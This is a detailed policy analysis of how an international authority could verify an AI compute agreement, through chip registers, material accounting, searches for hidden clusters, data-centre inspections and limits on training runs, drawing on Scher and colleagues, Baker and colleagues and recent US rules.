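Scher and Thiergart argue that an international authority should put more effort into following chips from the factory than into data centres, even though data centres seem the obvious target because they are large, hot and hard to move.

Their main reason is that a violator does not need a large data centre. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so a violator could split 100,000 H100s into 20 groups of 5,000. Even if this raised the cost by 30 percent, a state determined to cheat could afford it. Each group would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. It would not stand out, because the world already had around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts when Scher and Thiergart wrote. The US Navy alone operates about 100 reactors that could power such a group away from the public grid. The work chips do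 per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

A search for data centres would also be too broad. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings house secret government networks. Inspectors who got inside would still have to look for AI chips, and the factories that make those chips are few and known.

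These arguments assume that the cheater is a hostile and capable state. Scher and Thiergart think a focus on data centres is enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide things and employees can report them. For an international agreement, they want to monitor both chips and data centres. Chip tracking depends on the accuracy of its starting inventory, and chips that left the factory before the records began can be found only by other means, including searching for the buildings that house them.

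The rapid growth in compute is a reason to control new chips before existing ones. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at the same pace, an authority that recorded every new chip from today but no older ones would cover 84 percent of the world's compute after two years.

The missing 16 percent would be all the chips that exist today, perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents. The 100,000 chips in the example above are only 0.2 percent of that, so someone could still have enough unrecorded chips to cheat even if coverage were high. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how many chips governments could not quickly locate and monitor, and notes that some may be in sensitive military facilities. ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate of China's stock only to within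 a factor of ten. Recording new chips would keep this problem from growing, but inspectors would also have to look for the old ones.

### The case for tools, large sites or declared runs

Chip-making machines have the fewest suppliers of anything in the table, and existing export controls on them have had some effect. IFP, an American policy institute, says Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale because of American and allied controls on this equipment. Epoch AI also names equipment as China's first bottleneck, but makes the weaker claim that the controls raise costs. An authority that supervised ASML's sales could learn of a new factory years before it produced a chip.

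However, controls on tools would take effect slowly, because machines already installed would go on making chips. Such controls would also affect far more than AI chips. In 2022, high-end AI chips were less than 1 percent of all advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. The AI share of advanced production must be much larger now, but a strict limit on machines would still reduce the supply of phones and computers. Reports on where the machines go would burden their users far less than a ban on sales, and would give most of the early warning.

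The argument for starting with the largest data centres is that they could be controlled quickly. They are visible from space, their owners are known, and inspectors could enter them within months of an agreement. The five largest known sites together hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, perhaps a tenth of the world's stock.

All five belong to American companies, so the United States would have to open sites and China would not. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. A size threshold low enough to cover Horinger would also cover many more American data centres.

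Declarations of training runs need the least preparation. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Few organisations would have to report. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. A declaration also covers the training run itself, and an authority could compare it with the model the developer later released.

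Nobody can check that a list of declared training runs is complete without knowing what the remaining chips were doing. Developers would also have to reveal how much compute their leading models used, which some companies now share with only a few employees. If that information leaked, competitors and foreign governments would learn how much they needed to spend to catch up. Declarations would be a useful exercise in the first months, while the parties are still agreeing on definitions, but if they were the only control, the authority would have to trust developers to report honestly.

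### The objection that AI has outgrown hardware controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the focus on chips. It argues that smuggling has weakened export controls, that developers now gain a great deal from efficiency, and that countries benefit as much from spreading AI through their economies as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a highly competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. On this view, any single point of control will be circumvented. AI Frontiers adds that even an old atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually, so a slightly weaker model is still worth having.

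One reply is that the most advanced systems still need more hardware every year. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* contrasts the roughly 25,000 processors used to train GPT-4 with forecasts of millions for a single system by 2030. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit the compute of Chinese companies. It proposes instead to combine thresholds on training compute with checks on cloud customers and restrictions on the use of finished models. Thresholds and cloud checks both work better if someone knows where the chips are, so this is an argument for using other controls alongside hardware controls.

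The record of export controls is also an imperfect guide to how an international agreement would work. Smugglers have succeeded where the buyer's government did not object. If China signed the agreement, it would have to stop them, and inspectors could ask it for help. It might still cheat, but it would have to organise the evasion in secret, which is harder than tolerating smugglers.

Neither reply answers the concern about efficiency and copying. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give American developers a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models, as Heffernan reports in *United States vs China* (2026). But Chinese developers can train their own models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and IFP thinks this recovers about half the gap. These are rough figures for a contest between two countries.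 But if even a 16-fold difference in compute gives a lead of only six or seven months, an authority could not keep a capability out of reach by controlling chips alone. It would also have to protect the models from theft and imitation.

### What feasibility decides and what bargaining decides

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training runs across chips they have not located, so an inventory of chips has to come before any such limit can be reliable. Factory records should start immediately, because each month of delay adds to the chips that someone must later find. Declarations of chips, sites and runs need little equipment, so they can begin alongside those records. Inspections of large data centres can follow as soon as there are declarations to check. Finished models cannot be the first input to control, and protecting them requires security measures from the start.

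As in 1946, the parties would have to negotiate how much control the authority should have over each input and whose factories and data centres it should enter first, because feasibility does not settle either question. A plan that began only with TSMC would record mostly American purchases and miss Huawei's separate supply chain, while one that began with Chinese stocks would repeat the imbalance of the 1946 ore survey. The parties could open both supply chains to the authority on the same day, but that would still require delicate drafting, since most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which China claims and which has no seat at the United Nations.

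Chip-making machines may matter more for negotiating an agreement than for inspections. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that stronger export controls would keep open the option of using the allied "chokehold on compute" to support an international agency later. Washington could offer to relax those controls in return for inspections in China. The offer is most valuable while China cannot replace the foreign machines and memory, so Washington has reason to make it early if it believes Futurum's forecast and to wait if it believes Epoch AI's.

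## Counting chips and finding the missing ones

An authority would record AI chips in a register, a database with one entry for each chip, kept from manufacture to destruction. Registering new chips is mostly ordinary bookkeeping. The tens of millions of chips already sold are harder to register because nobody has a complete list of them.

### One chip's path through the register

The first entry comes from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a supervised data centre. The packaging plant is a natural place to assign the serial number, since the chip takes its final form there. The entry also needs to include the first buyer's name and the chip's model, so that the authority can convert the chip into H100-equivalents. Chips that fail their tests need entries as well, or a dishonest manufacturer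 could report good chips as scrap.

A printed serial number is easy to copy, but newer chips can prove their identity electronically. In cryptographic attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to respond to a query, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the response is genuine. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's tracking software includes attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper generation, such as the H100.

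Each sale changes a chip's entry in the register. If the seller and the buyer both have to report the sale, comparing their reports reveals a missing or mismatched one without an inspection. A chip may change hands several times in a few months, from its designer to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro and then to a cloud company. The register should list owner, location and main user separately, because a rental changes only the user.

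Between sales, holders report where their chips are. They can simply declare the location, or the chip can help to prove it. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 300 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

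Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. If the reply comes from the chip itself, the check can show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, but it isn't precise enough to show which building the chip is in.

Auditors then compare the register with the hardware, and they need only a sample. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing and auditors look for n of them at random, the chance that they discover at least one absence is

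1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives auditors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1 percent are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the holder can't bring in chips from elsewhere before the audit, so it is important that the audit be a surprise. An American bill on chip tracking calls only for "periodic" audits, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that a company with advance warning could rearrange its equipment.

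A chip should stay on the register until it is destroyed. Chips in large clusters often fail, and a faulty one may be repaired and returned, or the manufacturer may send a replacement with a new number. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

### What a gap in the accounts shows

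Material accounting uses these entries to work out how many chips a country should have. For any period:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction = expected stock

A hypothetical country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes none, imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 30,000. It should end the year with 1,320,000. If inspectors find 1,306,800, the gap is 13,200 chips, or 1 percent of the expected total.

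The gap between the records and the hardware could have several causes. Smugglers may have taken the chips, or the chips may be in transit or in a repair shop, or their owners may have thrown them away without telling anyone. Serial numbers help to distinguish these cases. Diversion is more likely if most of the missing chips came from one delivery to one buyer than if they came from hundreds of companies. Even then, the accounts don't show where the chips are or what they are computing.

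Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. A plant that processes plutonium can never measure it exactly, and some of it sticks to the pipes, so a small gap between the records and the measurements may not mean that any was taken. Chips are separate objects, so if none are missing, a correct count will match the records exactly. The authority must keep a separate account for each chip model, because a single total would not change if a company replaced its newest chips with the same number of old ones.

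Accounts can balance even when chips are missing. A false certificate of destruction leaves no gap, and neither do chips left out of the opening stock count, because inspectors have no record of them. False import figures are easier to catch because the exporting country has its own record of the shipment. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, which leaves production, destruction and the opening stock as sources of error. There are few factories, and inspectors can watch chips being destroyed, so the largest errors will probably be in the opening stock.

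### How many missing chips matter

Suppose that the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and that 1 percent of them are missing. Each performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about a fifth of an H100's peak speed. In a year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the missing 100,000 could perform

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the training of Grok 4. The real stock may now be close to 50 million H100-equivalents, and 1 percent of that would be half a million.

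The smaller the training runs that the agreement forbids, the more accurate the register must be. Four of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a fixed limit. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25, and the plan by Scher and colleagues at 10^24. One chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at the speed assumed here, so a violator would need about 79,000 missing chips to reach the highest limit within a year, 790 to reach the middle one and 79 to reach the lowest.

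An inventory of 10 million chips might be accurate to within 79,000, but is unlikely to be accurate to within 79. To be dangerous, the missing chips would also have to be held by one party and run together for a year, so 79 chips lost by 79 different owners would be harmless. This is the reason for a rule like the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, which directs the search toward clusters rather than stray chips.

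### Chips sold before the register began

Scher and colleagues describe how governments could find the existing clusters, starting with the largest. The table shows their schedule and how they rate the main methods for international checks. "High" means very useful, and "some" means useful but not reliable.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
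| Days needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| Deadline for registering | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Compulsory reporting | High | High | High | High | High |
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Satellites and aircraft | High | High | Some | – | – |
| Electricity use | High | High | – | – | – |
| Interviews and human sources | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
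| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 12 days, so authorities have 10 days to find it. The largest size is the exception, because 100,000 chips could finish such a run in under three hours. Governments would have to know where those clusters were before the agreement took effect, and under the plan they would start looking early.

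Compulsory reporting should account for most chips, because most owners have no reason to hide them. It won't reveal a cluster whose owner is determined to conceal it, but it makes concealment an offence and gives investigators a list to compare with sales records. A company that bought 5,000 chips and declared none would be among the first they visit.

Chip designers, server makers and distributors would provide sales records from the past few years. Even secret government projects probably bought their chips through a traceable seller at some point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these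 too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

That limit may be too low, because a known owner can still keep chips at an unknown site, especially if its government helps. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, though it estimates that it covers nearly half of the computing power in use. Resale and smuggling also make chips harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range too wide to be much use for an opening balance.

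Satellite imaging is the only method with a measured error rate. A computer program that sorted satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has rows of cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods than those described in open research.

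Electricity records also help find only sites above a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptomining sites. An AI site drawing only 100 kilowatts would be one among millions of ordinary customers. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the company's records.

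Intelligence services can also interview builders and technicians, gather reports from informants and monitor the black market. Most of these methods are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment, for example, have to be near the suspected building.

A challenge inspection can settle a suspicion about a particular site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. An estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, so other methods would first have to narrow down which sites to inspect.

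The voting rule is a bigger obstacle. The Council decides on challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the authority collects, for use in their own intelligence work. A refusal would also be informative, though it would not show what was in the building.

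Scher and colleagues rate only paper records and whistleblowers highly for every size of cluster. Even a secret project needs researchers, electricians and cooling engineers, and the draft offers asylum to people who report such a project. Nobody can estimate in advance how many would come forward. Small sites employ fewer people who could talk, and some reports would be mistaken or malicious.

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each missed half of all hidden sites would together miss only one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). This advantage is weaker against a state that carefully hides a site, because it will try to defeat all the methods at once. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. On current evidence, the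 first inventory could support a limit of around 10^27 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

### What national rules already record

No government runs a full chip register, but several are starting to collect some of the information one would contain. The United States has gone furthest, because it needs this information to enforce its export controls.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from a restricted country, such as China or Russia, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 =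 15,832, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, and covers access through intermediaries. Chips already installed can come under the rule later if their operator starts serving such a customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

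The rule's licences and reports are its most useful parts for a register. About 40 countries already needed a licence to receive advanced American chips (The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)), and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American-owned companies in these five are exempt, but the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report them every month (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The government will therefore learn a good deal about imports into Southeast Asia and much less about chips in allied countries. The rule also formally ended a worldwide licence requirement from January 2025, which would have covered more exports but which the government never enforced.

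The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would come closer to a real register. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. This could be an on-site audit, a statement by a reliable company that it still has all its chips, or a ping-based location check. The Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or ships them.

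That record would be optional, and Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The June text also excludes all chips inside the United States and doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes or a remote "kill switch". Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to add the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has not yet passed the package.

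The chip industry's trade association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, one of the association's members, had told him privately that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is about half a percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how it will check locations.

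Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. If Malaysia shared its figures, investigators could compare the imports with American export reports for the same shipments. The electricity figures would offer a rough check on whether the chips were still there. If a data centre had imported 10,000 H100s but used almost no power, for example, the chips might have been moved elsewhere.

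China's new rules help least with counting chips. In October 2026 China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies under export control, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. Beijing could learn from the registrations which companies are taking advanced technology abroad, but they are not an inventory of the hardware in China.

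### From national records to an international register

Even if all these measures worked, they would leave out the two stocks of chips that rivals most want to see. The American bill covers only chips abroad, although most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and neither country's rules would give outsiders a count of the Huawei chips in China. An international register would have to include both stocks and the output of the factories that supply them.

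The countries would also need to record the same things in the same way. The United States measures processing performance and asks where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, while Malaysia plans to ask about imports and power. A common register needs one list of chip models, one method of converting them into H100-equivalents, and agreed definitions of owner, holder and user. It also needs matching reports from both sides of every cross-border sale.

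Changing who may see the entries would be harder. The authority would need the right to see the original records and choose its own audits, because national totals could hide the errors it was looking for. Location data for many Nvidia chips abroad would go to a service that Nvidia runs, and Beijing is unlikely to let an American company keep the world's register. The part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers is open source, so Chinese engineers could inspect it, but the parties would still need a neutral body to receive the data. Military sites would need special arrangements, such as a count by inspectors who may report only the total.

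The purpose of the records would have to change too. American agencies collect them to catch smugglers and cut off Chinese buyers. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips to an authority that shared its data with Washington would be supplying evidence against itself and its suppliers. Unless the agreement protected companies from punishment for what they declared, those with the most smuggled chips would have the strongest reason not to declare them. An amnesty with a deadline could make the opening stock count much more accurate, but Washington would have to forgive violations it is now working hard to punish.

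Finally, no government could keep the power to switch off its part of the register. The June version of the American bill lets the Commerce Department, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, waive the tracking requirements if they harm American companies' competitiveness. A national rule can contain such a clause, but under an international agreement a waiver would leave other countries unable to check the accounts of the country that used it.

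## Supervising data centres and training runs

A register can show that a building holds 10,000 AI chips, but not whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. An authority has to observe the chips in use to find out. The methods range from counting the chips to keeping inspectors at the site, and each more intrusive method exposes more of the owner's business.

### From a head count to resident inspectors

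On the first visit, inspectors compare the chips in the racks with the register, then install cameras so that nobody can remove or swap chips unnoticed between visits. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check a building against its plans during construction, as the IAEA does, so that the owner can't include a hidden room.

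A site's electricity use and heat output show how busy its chips are. With meters on the servers, the authority can account for computing time much as it uses the register to account for chips. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its declared jobs should have needed only 6.8 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the chips could have performed about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP in the other 400,000 chip-hours.

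The gap may be innocent. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody can simply infer a chip's calculation speed from its power draw, because chips achieve from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. Weather also affects speed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A dishonest operator could exploit this variation by declaring that an efficient job was inefficient and using the spare hours for something else.

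Another approach is to limit the links between chips, which restricts what the chips can do instead of measuring it. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, which contain a correction for every parameter in the model. Inference only needs text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

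By a rough calculation, this limit could make ordinary training impractical while letting text inference run at nearly full speed. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second at 4 bytes each, and the authority allows ten times that rate, or 4 megabytes per second. A model with 100 billion parameters has about 200 gigabytes of gradients at 2 bytes each. Sending them out once would take about 14 hours, and ordinary training sends them after each of its many thousands of steps. A model that produces video would need a looser limit.

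However, 128 chips can train a model on their own. At the same speed per chip, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, but 10^27 would take them about 600 years. Link limits therefore suit an agreement that bans only very large runs.

Usage records provide more information because they describe the jobs themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies keep a database of all their computing. Each entry would give the chip-hours a job used and details such as the chip type, the user, the model, the data, and whether the job was for research or for serving customers. An operator could falsify such a log, so a stronger version has the chip sign each record. This relies on "secure boot", a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. The software then records which code and data produced which result and signs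 the record with the chip's secret key.

Records may still describe work that never happened, so the authority can test them by repeating samples of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves snapshots of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The authority picks one at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from that point, and checks whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. For inference, it can repeat a sample of requests.

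Sampling catches a training record that is false throughout, but it can miss a single false segment. If a developer splices two different runs together, only one of perhaps 1,000 segments is wrong, and repeating 20 segments gives a 2 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues suggest adding quick tests of every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters or checking whether the model remembers the data it saw most recently. A more sophisticated developer could write "training" code that only copies in finished parameters disguised as data, so the authority would have to examine the code as well. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and not very extensively.

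Neither government would send its best models to the other's computers, so Baker and colleagues propose repeating the jobs on small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard. The authority would supply and operate the machines, and the developer's side would control what information left the cluster.

Stationing inspectors at the site is the most intrusive option and depends least on new technology. Every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States already has two resident government inspectors, so there is a precedent in private industry. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive facilities to have more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. If the available methods can't show that chips are being used within the rules, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off. Owners therefore have a strong interest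 in the other methods being ready, because a failure of verification would stop lawful work too.

### Six layers of verification

In their July 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to sort the main methods into six layers. A complete layer would establish four things by itself:

- the declared jobs ran as declared
- those jobs obeyed the rules
- the declared chips did no other large jobs
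- nobody has a large group of undeclared chips

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks to get past a layer, so each layer is about as strong as its weakest check. Several layers give some protection if one fails.

| Layer | What it could prove | How ready it is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced each result | Some chips have the features, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them | Software that sees through disguised jobs; vetted designs, and proof that finished chips match them |
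| Network taps, devices that copy data passing between chips | That the traffic fits the declared jobs and no others | Not ready | A way to work out the job from the traffic; suitable taps; trusted clusters |
| Sensors for power and heat, combined with repeated samples | That real, declared jobs explain nearly all the chips' work | Not ready | Tests for faked jobs; good predictions of a job's power use; sensors and tamper-proof casings |
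| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four points, if someone who knows comes forward | Nearly ready | Knowledge of how many people a violation needs and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any of the four points, through contradictions or admissions | Nearly ready | Knowledge of how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Any of the four points, even without the other side's consent | In use | Evidence that other countries can check |

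Chip security could give the most detailed picture, but its record is poor. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that 55 weaknesses in related Intel and AMD technology became public in 2024. An attacker who owns the chip and has a government's resources would be far more dangerous. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Still, the UK AI Security Institute has already used chip security features in a small pilot that ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Checking a rival would be much harder than running a pilot between willing partners, but the pilot shows that the basic method works.

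Taps avoid some of these problems because the authority's own suppliers can build them, but they must handle enormous amounts of data. At 100 gigabytes per second, a common rate between servers, traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap must either keep a random sample or analyse the traffic as it passes. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster and often proprietary. Encrypted traffic also reveals little unless the owner shares the key inside a secure device.

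Scher and Thiergart were optimistic about a combination of these ideas, in which a guarded processor beside each AI chip takes snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can reach. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then add it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in 2026 that such mechanisms were still not good enough. A lack of funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, enough to buy about 130 H100s.

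The three layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because a state tampering with its chips would need engineers, who could later report it. Large models have involved many people. OpenAI lists 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind lists 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project could manage with a small, carefully watched group, and AI is taking over more of the engineering, which leaves fewer potential witnesses.

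Baker and colleagues sketched a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they found, so they believe states could eventually be confident in such a system. But they designed it for very large jobs, such as one that runs on 5,000 chips for three months, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed here. A job of 10^24 FLOP is 16 times smaller and might fall within the sensors' margin of error.

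### Declaring, approving and limiting a run

The authority supervises sites to learn what chips are doing. The agreement must also define what they may do, and most proposals do this by setting rules for individual training runs.

The mildest rule would require countries to declare their training runs. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, takes as its test case an agreement between the United States and China to announce every run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither country would have to stop anything, but each would learn of the other's progress earlier. This could appeal to the two governments if both expect to keep developing AI, but a country that believes it can win a lasting lead has little reason to give such warning.

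Scher and colleagues go much further, combining declaration with approval and an absolute limit. Their draft also sets a stricter limit for "post-training", which covers any training after a model's initial training and all further training of models that predate the agreement. The last column of the table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would need to reach the top of each band.

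| Size of run (FLOP) | New model | Post-training | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free | 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | 6 months |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned | 5 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned | – |

The times follow from the speed of the cluster. Sixteen chips at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second perform 6.4 × 10^15 together, so

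10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

and 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips reach half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic instead of a fifth.

On either assumption, the cluster limit is the main means of enforcing the ban on large runs. Someone with 16 chips could lawfully keep them in an office, but would need years to train a forbidden model. Anyone with more chips must put them in a monitored site, where a large run should be visible. The cluster limit does little to enforce the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which the same 16 chips could pass in under three weeks without anyone noticing. For small owners, the threshold is therefore mainly a legal duty. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

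A developer who wants approval must provide all the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the training site, before it begins. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. During the run, the agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The inspectors may not take data away, but companies would still be seriously concerned about trade secrets. The procedure also gives the United States and China a veto over medium-sized training runs in every member country.

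Modern chips can work with very short numbers, and a developer might claim that an operation on these should count as only a fraction of a normal one. The draft's definition of a FLOP rules this out by having the authority count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

The ban would apply to many ordinary projects. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the permitted compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead and set the limit low.

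### Ways around a limit on run size

A developer who starts from an existing model needs far less new compute than one who starts from nothing. The limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training addresses this, but 16 unmonitored chips could exceed it within about six months. The draft also applies the limit to each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would each need no approval, yet together they would exceed the limit. Negotiators could instead apply the limit to all the training a model has received. That would work for models whose history inspectors know, but many powerful models are free to download, and a private copy comes with no record of what its owner has done to it.

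Inference is a bigger gap. Since 2024, OpenAI's o-series and similar models have shown that a finished model can solve harder problems if it does more computing for each answer. A limit on training restricts neither this nor the number of copies of a model someone runs. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable in August 2025, when it was not obvious that running existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgment is harder to defend now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and see evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. A state could obey every limit on training while using a million chips to run AI systems that do AI research.

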